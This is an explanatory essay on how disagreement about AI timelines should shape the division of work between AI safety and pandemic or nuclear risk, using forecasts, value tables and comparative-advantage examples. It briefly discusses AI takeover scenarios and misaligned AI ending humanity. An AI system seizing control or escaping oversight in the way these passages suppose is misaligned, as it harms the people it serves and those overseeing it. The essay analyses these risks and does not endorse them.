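# Gains from trade between people with short and long AI timelines

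## AI timelines and the proposal to divide the work

People who try to prevent global catastrophes disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world. Some expect this within a few years and others not for decades. Their timelines affect whether they see AI as more pressing than risks such as a pandemic or nuclear war. One proposal is to divide the work by timeline, so that people who expect transformative AI soon work on AI safety and those who expect it later work on the other risks.

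Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Omar, are choosing careers. They have the same values, and each wants above all to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ruth expects transformative AI within five years, while Omar expects it in about thirty. They have argued about this, and neither has changed their mind. Under the proposal, they stop arguing, Ruth goes into AI safety, and Omar works on pandemics.

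AI safety work includes research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend), tests for deception and dangerous abilities, and policy, from company rules to treaties. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that engineers could help by building devices that the US and China could use to verify an agreement to slow AI down. Other-risk work includes vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, arms control to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and resilience work, such as plans for feeding people after a disaster, whatever its cause.

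### A timeline is a set of probabilities

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it. If Ruth thinks transformative AI is 60% likely to arrive within five years, her credence in that claim is 0.6. An AI timeline is a series of such credences, one for each span of years, with some probability left for "much later" or "never".

Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but a single date is a poor summary of his forecast. In early 2026 he gave a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was in 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put 28% on arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% on the next,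 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. On his figures, someone who planned only for the term containing his median would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

*Transformative AI* here means AI able to change civilization drastically, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress or by taking over the world if its goals went wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a similar target for his forecasts. He told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that he chose it because he wants to know the deadline for finishing work on alignment. Ord admits that the definition is vague, but he argues that a more precise target, such as AI that can do 99% of today's remote jobs, leaves forecasters arguing about the last 1% of jobs and having to work out separately how that date relates to the deadline.

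Most published forecasts have some other target. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may be forecasting, which can be years apart. They include the first system with some particular capability, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

The AI Futures Project uses a series of increasingly advanced AI milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

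Survey organisers and forecasting sites use other thresholds. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the second, stricter question requires robotic skills that an AI wouldn't need to speed up science, but not the ability to carry out long projects or come up with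 new scientific ideas.

The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the median answer was only a 20% chance by 2079. Occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours notes, so it is hard to see what beliefs would justify so large a gap.

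Forecasters also differ in what they assume. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a 5–20% chance to something like their proposed US–China agreement, under which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive only in 2040. Anyone planning a career around the actual arrival date also has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

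### The spread in 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote at the AI Futures Project, is the newest of the short forecasts. The table lists it alongside the others, each with its own target.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
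| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027; middle half from September 2026 to November 2029 | About July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI | Median November 2030 | About July 2026 |
| Ord, speaking to Wiblin | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | About 2025 |
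| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI as defined above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at predicting political and economic events.)

The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives this century, so its overall forecast is later than they suggest. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about 20%. Ord gives a 50% chance by 2038, and his target is arguably harder to reach, so the two forecasts are far apart.

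Only the top two rows reflect a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and guessed that AI causes roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4%. They then tried several ways of extrapolating to a Superhuman AI Researcher and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

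Others also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months at the present pace, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but rejects the conclusion. The finding is about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because the data needed for other fields may be slow to collect. METR measured nothing relevant to that later step. So Ruth and Omar could agree that AI will run AI research by 2028 and still disagree by decades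 about when transformative AI will arrive.

Forecasters' track records give some reason to put less weight on the older and longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are about near-term capabilities, though, so they don't show how long the step that Tadepalli describes will take.

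### Short and long are matters of degree

A *short-timelines person* thinks transformative AI is likely within a few years, and a *long-timelines person* thinks it is unlikely. No threshold separates them, and their probability distributions overlap a good deal. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when remote jobs would be automated. Their curves had the same shape, with an early peak and a long tail, but were spread over different lengths of time.

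By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and one that Ord gave at about the same time overlap by about 70%. Ord put about 20% of his probability on the next five years, 30% on the years from then to 2038, and 50% on everything later. Kokotajlo put about 50%, 25% and 25% on roughly the same periods. Adding the smaller figure from each period gives 20% + 25% + 25% = 70%. Using shorter periods would lower the total somewhat, and the two men were not forecasting quite the same thing. Ord told Wiblin in July that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

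People with short timelines also give some probability to longer ones. In the group's August forecasts, Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder, the least advanced milestone, would arrive by January 2035. That left a 20% chance that even this milestone would take longer. The November update must have narrowed the overlap with people like Ord, but a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 still leaves a 35–65% chance that it will take longer.

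People's timelines can also change several times during a career in pandemic prevention. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's median moving from 2027 to 2028 by April 2025, to the end of 2029 by that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. In July 2026 he told Rodriguez and Cox that he expected the full automation of AI research, a somewhat earlier milestone, by the end of 2028. By November he thought it would probably happen in 2027.

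Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years, and Omar thinks there is a 10% chance. Ruth still thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will take longer, as Omar expects, and Omar gives some weight to Ruth's shorter timeline, so each has some reason to want the other's work done.

### What would count as a gain

How much reason someone has to work in a field depends on what others are already doing. The *marginal value* of work in a field is the good done by one more unit of work or money, given the work and money already going into it. For a virologist who joins a vaccine laboratory, it is what the laboratory achieves with her minus what it would have achieved without her. Most fields have *diminishing returns*, meaning that marginal value falls as the field fills up. For example, the tenth team to test whether a new AI model will help make bioweapons mostly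 finds the same obvious flaws as the first. Ruth can therefore believe that AI is the greatest danger and still be glad that Omar works on pandemics, if AI safety is crowded enough.

An agreement also has to be compared with the *default*, which is what each party would do without it. If Ruth was going to work on AI safety anyway, and Omar on pandemics, their agreement changes nothing and neither gains. An agreement is *better for both than the default* if each prefers its outcome by their own credences. Suppose Ruth is a trained virologist with no gift for programming, and Omar is a programmer who knows no biology. If each follows their own forecast, both end up in the field that suits them less. If they swap, both fields get better work, which they can both welcome without agreeing about AI. But the swap puts Ruth, who has short timelines, in pandemics and Omar, who has long timelines,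 in AI safety, which is the reverse of the simple proposal.

That leaves three separate questions. First, does the best work to do depend on when transformative AI arrives? Second, if it does, can people with different timelines both do better by agreeing on who does what than by each following their own forecast? Third, would that division of work do more good than having everyone act on the average forecast? The average of Ruth's and Omar's credences, their *consensus credence*, is 35%. If they both acted on it, they might well choose the same field, whereas Ord would rather see people specialise across a portfolio of time horizons.

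## Why the best use of effort may depend on when AI arrives

Ruth and Omar disagree about when transformative AI will come, but they could still agree about what would be most worth doing if it came in five years and what would be most worth doing if it came in forty. The proposal to divide the work by timeline depends on those two answers being different. The usual argument that they differ has three premises: other risks build up year by year, transformative AI ends the build-up one way or another, and AI safety work done today matters most if AI is near.

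### How risk builds up

Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, a pandemic or some other non-AI cause is 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in *n* years is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.5% over five years and 3.9% over forty. If Omar's work lowers the yearly risk by a tenth, to 0.09%, the chance of a catastrophe falls by about 0.05 percentage points over five years and 0.39 over forty, nearly eight times as much.

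The 0.1% is only an illustration, but it falls within the range of forecasts for nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. Spread evenly over twenty years, those are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

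Transformative AI might stop this build-up. A superintelligence with good goals might be able to prevent pandemics and keep the peace, and one that wiped out humanity would leave nobody at risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A *step risk* comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow if the transition happens later.

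One reason for the premise about AI safety work is that researchers mostly experiment on the AI systems of their day, and their results are more likely to apply to transformative AI if engineers build it with similar techniques. A long wait also gives governments and donors time to notice the problem and pay for work on it. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to illustrate how much timing could matter to a funder. If the median arrival date is ten years away, the model's best plan is to spend 5% of the available money on AI safety each year during that decade. If the median is 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year, and if it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first fifty years.

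### A table of values

The three premises suggest a table like this one, which uses made-up numbers to show the good done by a year of work, in arbitrary units.

| | AI comes soon | AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | 10 | 2 |
| Other-risk work | 2 | 6 |

Let *p* be a person's credence that AI comes soon. A year of AI safety work then has an expected value of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. A year of other-risk work has an expected value of 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*. The two are equal when 12*p* = 4, so the break-even credence is one third. Ruth's credence is 60%, so she values AI safety work at 6.8 and other-risk work at 3.6. Omar's is 10%, so he values them at 2.8 and 5.6. Their consensus credence of 35% is just above the break-even.

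The break-even credence that AI will come soon depends on the loss from each mistake. Choosing other-risk work loses 8 if AI comes soon, and choosing AI safety loses 4 if it comes later, so the break-even credence is 4 / (8 + 4), or one third. Reducing only one of these losses moves the threshold, so each premise can be tested by working out which entries it changes and by how much.

If only years of exposure mattered, other-risk work would be worth about an eighth as much with AI five years away as with AI forty years away, and the 2 in the bottom row would be 0.75. The table uses 2 because some risks may outlast the arrival of AI and some other-risk work may help the arrival go well. Using 0.75 instead would make little difference, lowering the break-even only to 30%.

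Ruth also still has reason to care about pandemics, despite her short timelines. If "soon" means five years and "later" means forty, she puts the chance of a non-AI catastrophe before AI arrives at 1.9% (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3.9%), about half of Omar's 3.6%. Most of her 1.9% comes from the 40% chance she gives to AI arriving later.

### Does AI make other work useless?

Some people go beyond the claims in the table and hold that short timelines make work outside AI useless, or nearly so. The most common argument is that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve the other problems anyway, better than people could. Even if that is true, what happens in the years before it arrives still matters. The argument would also make work on AI safety useless, because one could equally say that AI will solve that.

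It also needs an account of how AI would solve each problem. After a vaccine is invented, a government still has to approve it, a factory has to make it and people have to agree to take it. Intelligence helps less with some of these steps than with others. AI may also help people who make a problem worse. The builders of bioweapons would use it too, although nobody would use it to spread malaria. Arms control looks especially hard to leave to AI, since its main obstacle is that governments don't trust one another.

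A more pessimistic argument is that a misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else will have mattered. This is a reason to discount other work, but only by the probability of that outcome. Someone who thinks it 10% likely should value preventing pandemics at 90% of what they otherwise would, and someone who thinks it 90% likely should value it at 10%. Nuclear war could also make most other projects pointless, but few people concluded during the Cold War that everyone should work on preventing it.

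Others advise saving money and deciding later, because they expect AI to make today's plans obsolete. But the same uncertainty applies to plans for AI safety. If people stop working on a problem, its experts leave and may not come back. Waiting is particularly bad for risks that build up each year, because the world remains exposed in the meantime.

All three arguments treat the arrival of AI as a single event that shapes everything after it. It might instead be a series of changes that reach different countries and industries years apart. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and much of the older work on diplomacy and conventional arms still mattered after nuclear weapons were invented. AI could be more disruptive than nuclear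 weapons, but Russell's mistake is a reason not to set the bottom-left entry of the table to zero.

None of this shows that Omar should work on pandemics. The best objection is that AI can *outweigh* other work without *undercutting* it, since AI safety might be worth more even if pandemic prevention is exactly as valuable as it was before anyone worried about AI. Suppose AI safety scored 10 if AI came soon and 7 if it came later, while other-risk work scored 6 either way. AI safety would then be the better choice however likely early arrival was. The argument from the table depends on AI partly undercutting other-risk work, whose value falls by two thirds, from 6 to 2, if AI arrives early.

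### AI can raise the other risks first

AI may make several other risks worse before it ends any of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

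Another estimate, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, is that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI greatly widens the group of people able to carry out such an attack. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

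A trial with 153 novices gives some reason for doubt. Over eight weeks they attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of the AI group finished the three main tasks, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the trial is now old by AI standards, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

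There is less evidence about nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states may build AI into their command and control systems, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) treats this as something that could change strategic stability.

AI-assisted epidemics matter on long timelines too, because a longer wait means more years with AI that is good enough to help an attacker but not good enough to end the threat. If AI doubled the yearly risk in both cases, and Omar's work still removed the same share of it, the bottom row of the table would become 4 and 12. The break-even would rise from 33% to 62.5%, and Ruth, at 60%, would do slightly more good working on pandemics than on AI safety (7.2 against 6.8). If the danger were instead concentrated in the last few years before transformative AI, only the short-timeline entry would go up. Raising it from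 2 to 5 would put the break-even at 44%.

Safeguards could shrink the effect. The institute's experts also considered a case in which AI allowed half of non-experts to make a flu virus. They put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% without new safeguards, and at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Pandemic work could bring this reduction of 0.85 percentage points a year well before AI transforms the world. But an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far from the kind of catastrophe that Ruth and Omar most want to prevent, so these percentages can't be combined directly with the 0.1%.

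### Is AI safety work worth most if AI is near?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question whether AI safety work does more good if AI arrives soon. They ask how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

They divide the good that effort can do into two kinds. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. *Trajectory impact* is how much the effort improves a future without a takeover, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Avoiding a takeover is worth less if a dictator would probably end up in control anyway. People who say that effort counts most on short timelines tend to overlook this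 and consider only how much they could reduce the risk of a takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill each gave four probabilities for each date and multiplied them to estimate how good the future would be without a takeover. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it.

| Chance of success, without an AI takeover (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
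| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think well and can strike deals with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16.)

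Taylor and MacAskill both give the highest value to AI arriving in 2035. They think a faster arrival raises the risk of a coup, and that a slower one makes China more likely to lead, which would concentrate power more. By Taylor's numbers, someone should focus on AI arriving in 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 case. By MacAskill's, they would need to reduce it by at least 54% more.

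They think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once plausibly meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train people or start organisations, so they should aim closer to 2035. People working on the trajectory should tentatively aim for around 2045, mainly because the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher on long timelines. The 10 in the table therefore suits an experienced alignment researcher better than it suits a donor. It is also too high for someone changing careers, who might still be retraining when AI arrives.

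The estimates also affect Omar's work. Preventing a pandemic is worth more if the future it protects would be better, so a better future raises both entries in the "later" column by the same proportion. If "later" means 2035, the break-even credence rises from 33% to 39% on Taylor's numbers and to 44% on MacAskill's. If "later" means 2045, the break-even credence falls to about 27% on Taylor's numbers (using 0.16) and stays at about 33% on MacAskill's. These changes are small given how uncertain the inputs are. Taylor and MacAskill call several of their figures "illegible guesses", and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

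Their row for other catastrophes also provides a rough check on how fast those risks build up. Moving the date from 2027 to 2045 adds two percentage points of risk on Taylor's figures and three on MacAskill's, or about 0.11 and 0.17 points a year, close to the illustrative 0.1%.

### AI risk against the sum of other risks

The size of the other risks matters as much as how they build up. McAleese compares them using estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which concern existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord put the risk from AI this century at about 10%. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Together with natural hazards such as asteroids, these state risks come to only about 0.003% a year.

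New technologies account for much more of the risk. Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, unforeseen risks 1 in 30 and other human-made risks 1 in 50. Treating them as independent, McAleese gets a total of about 8%, not far from the 10% for AI. Spread over a century, 8% is a little under 0.1% a year. Ord's estimates roughly support the illustrative figure, but nearly all of the risk comes from engineered pandemics and other new dangers, and only about a hundredth comes from nuclear war. Someone who cares only about existential risk has a much stronger reason to follow Omar into pandemic work than into arms control, unless they think peace between the great powers would also make AI safer. McAleese thinks it would, because a war could end cooperation on AI.

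The estimate for engineered pandemics is disputed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, and the median expert on biological risks put it at 1%. Both are well below Ord's 1 in 30, though his estimate covers more than extinction. For anyone who counted only extinction and used the superforecasters' figure, the bottom row of the table would be close to zero.

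McAleese asks whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the yearly state risk, which favours delay. The case for delay is weaker when the risks from other new technologies are included. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, it can help with engineered pandemics. If it arrives last, humanity has to survive each of the other technologies without its help and then face the risk from AI.

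McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research by the whole field removes ten times as much risk as a year of complete safety from everything else. Taken at face value, this would put AI safety first on any timeline. But the guess is about the field's average progress. To decide where to work, Ruth needs to know how much one more researcher would add, which could be far less in a crowded field.

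### Fast and slow projects

Timelines matter more for some work on other risks than for the rest. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Tristan Cook divides global health and animal welfare projects into "fast" ones, whose benefits come almost immediately and soon end, and "slow" ones, which produce benefits for years. In one run of his model, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median date of AGI from 2040 to 2030 increases spending on fast projects in the model.

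The distinction also applies to pandemics and nuclear war. The table below shows how many years of protection four hypothetical projects would each give before AI arrives.

| Project | AI in 5 years | AI in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Masks available now that expire after five years | 5 | 5 |
| Disease surveillance that starts in a year and then continues | 4 | 39 |
| A crisis hotline that takes three years to agree | 2 | 37 |
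| A training programme that first pays off after ten years | 0 | 30 |

The masks are worth the same on either timeline, while the training programme is worthless if AI comes in five years and ends the risk. The hotline resembles a real proposal for a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The median expert consulted by Williams and colleagues thought the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and gave it a 15% chance of being set up if governments had to decide within three years, or 25% if $500 million were spent promoting it. The $500 million would therefore lower the risk by 2.5% of its present level on average, but only once the network was running.

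A fast project can also suit people whose credence is in the middle. Suppose such a project is worth 5 whenever AI arrives. With the original table's values for the other options, slower other-risk work is best for anyone whose credence in "soon" is below 25%, AI safety is best for anyone above 37.5%, and the fast project is best for anyone in between. Conrad (2026) gives similar advice in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. He funds alternatives to meat and thinks there is at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within six years. He wants funders who stay outside AI to support more projects that would still be valuable if AI arrives that soon.

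### When timelines would not matter

Ruth and Omar could ignore timelines if the two rows of the table were equal. If both rows were 8 and 5, for example, they would do as much good in either field and could choose by skill or taste. For the rows to be equal, other-risk work would have to do as much good as AI safety work if AI came soon, perhaps because engineered pandemics were the main way that early AI systems caused disasters. AI safety work done now would also have to keep its value for decades, perhaps because it trained researchers and built institutions that were still useful when AI arrived.

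Crowding can make timelines stop mattering by leaving one row at least as high as the other in both columns. If AI safety became so crowded that its entries fell to a fifth of their present size, to 2 and 0.4, even Ruth would do better in pandemics. If the entries for other-risk work fell to a third, to 0.7 and 2, even Omar would do better in AI safety. Timelines would also stop mattering if the rows were equal, but crowding can't make them equal, because new arrivals in a field lower both of its entries roughly in proportion. AI safety would still be worth five times as much if AI came soon as if it came later, and other-risk work a third as much.

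## Comparative advantage and job swaps between causes

The table of values treats a year of work in a field as equally useful whoever does it. But if Ruth is a virologist and Omar is a programmer, each has the skills for the job that the other's timelines favor. A swap can then be better for both, although each also has a reason to back out.

### What comparative advantage means

A person has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less of another task to do it than other people would. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* reprints an example that the economist James Mill published in 1821. In it, Poland can produce a certain amount of cloth with 100 days' labour and a certain amount of corn with another 100. If England needs 150 days for each, neither country gains from trade, because Poland is ahead by the same ratio in both. If England needs 150 days for the cloth but 200 for the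 corn, England should make cloth and Poland should grow corn, even though Poland is better at both. For each load of corn that England gives up, it gets a third more cloth than Poland would.

People often mistake *absolute advantage*, which is being the best at something, for comparative advantage. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, describes people who consider applying to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of them reason that they should stay in their current jobs because nobody in the world is better at optimising their employer's obscure database. But the world may need a middling graphic designer at a useful charity more than it needs the best person to optimise that database. Caring most about a task is neither kind of advantage. Ruth's short timelines give her a motive to work on AI safety without making her good at it.

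80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses the term in a slightly different sense. In its example, Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 and 4. If outreach has room for both, both should go there. If each field has only one opening, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped. 80,000 Hours concludes that Dave's comparative advantage is in research, because he gives up only 3 units by doing it, while Carlie would give up 5.

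By the ratio definition, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research instead, because her research is worth 29% as much as her outreach, while Dave's is worth only 25% as much as his. Ratios are the right guide when people can divide their time. Carlie could do 1 unit of research in half her time, and the two of them would then produce 7.5 units of outreach, compared with 7 if Dave did the research. But when each job needs one person full-time, ratios can mislead, and it is safer to compare the total output of each assignment.

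### When skills and beliefs point in different directions

Ana and Ben can each take a job working on AI safety or on other risks. The table shows how many units of work each would produce in a year.

| | AI safety work | Other-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1.4 | 1 |

Ana has a comparative advantage in other-risk work, and Ben has one in AI safety. Suppose first that Ana's credence that AI comes soon is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.7, so Ana has the longer timelines. If each unit of work has the value the table gives for a year's work, Ana would do 10.4 units of good in other-risk work and 3.6 in AI safety, and Ben would do 3.2 in other-risk work and 10.64 in AI safety. Each already prefers the job that suits them, so they have nothing to trade.

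Suppose Ana's credence is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.2. Ana values a unit of AI safety work at 7.6 and a unit of other-risk work at 3.2. She is twice as productive in other-risk work, but she would still do only 6.4 units of good there, so she chooses AI safety. Ben values the units at 3.6 and 5.2. He is 1.4 times as productive in AI safety, but he would do 5.04 units of good there and 5.2 in other-risk work, so he narrowly prefers other-risk work. Their beliefs lead them both to choose the job in which they are less productive.

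Between them, Ana and Ben produce 1 unit of each kind of work. If they swapped jobs, they would produce 1.4 units of AI safety work and 2 units of other-risk work. The total value would rise from 10.8 to 17.04 by Ana's credence, and from 8.8 to 15.44 by Ben's. Because the swap produces more of both kinds of work, it is better at every credence. Ana and Ben don't have to agree on when AI will arrive, or even on the table of values, as long as they agree that more work of either kind does some good.

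A swap like this is only useful if people's beliefs are strong enough to outweigh their skills when they choose jobs. Ana would choose other-risk work on her own if her credence were below 62.5%, and Ben would choose AI safety if his were above about 21%. Their average credence is 45%, so in this example they would both take the right jobs if they acted on the average, and would do better than if they divided the work by timeline.

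### Each would rather the other moved

The swap is also a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. The next table shows the total value of Ana's and Ben's work in each case.

| | By Ana's credence | By Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Only Ana moves | 9.6 | 15.6 |
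| Only Ben moves | 18.24 | 8.64 |
| Both move | 17.04 | 15.44 |

Ana would most like Ben to join her in AI safety, and Ben would most like Ana to join him in other-risk work. Both are counting the good done for the world, not benefits to themselves. If Ben has already moved, Ana can add another 1.2 units by her own estimate by staying put, whereas Ben would add only 0.16 by staying after Ana had moved. Both amounts are small compared with the gain from the swap, which is 6.24 by Ana's credence and 6.64 by Ben's.

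Ana is more tempted to stay put while Ben moves if she is better than him at both jobs. Suppose she would produce 1.8 units of AI safety work instead of 1. She still has a comparative advantage in other-risk work, but the swap now loses 0.4 units of AI safety work and gains 1 unit of other-risk work. By her credence, the total rises only from 16.88 to 17.04 if both move, but it would be 24.32 if only Ben moved. The swap is also no longer good at every credence, since anyone who puts more than about 72% on "soon" would reject it. An agreement between Ana and Ben is much safer if each is better than the other at the job they are moving to.

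*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009) describes the same problem with two doctors in a village epidemic. One is over 99% sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. In separate rooms, each can choose either 5,000 doses of the drug they believe in or 10,000 doses of the other one. The village gets 5,000 doses that work if both doctors choose the drug they believe in, but 10,000 if both choose the one they think is useless.

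Some readers replied that a doctor shouldn't stay so confident after learning that an equally good colleague is sure of the opposite. If both doctors moved to 50%, each would take the larger package without an agreement, just as Ana and Ben would choose the right jobs at 45%. Another reader said he would talk his colleague into cooperating and then take the 5,000 doses he believed in.

The dilemma disappears if one person decides for both. Wentworth's *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* gives the example of a dictator who wants as many buildings as possible on his islands but has to feed the builders. He should assign banana growing to the people with the greatest comparative advantage in it, even though nobody is trading. In the same way, a foundation that paid both salaries could offer Ana the pandemic job and Ben the AI job. Without a common employer, they have to trust each other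 or find a way to enforce the agreement.

### Talent trading and its difficulties

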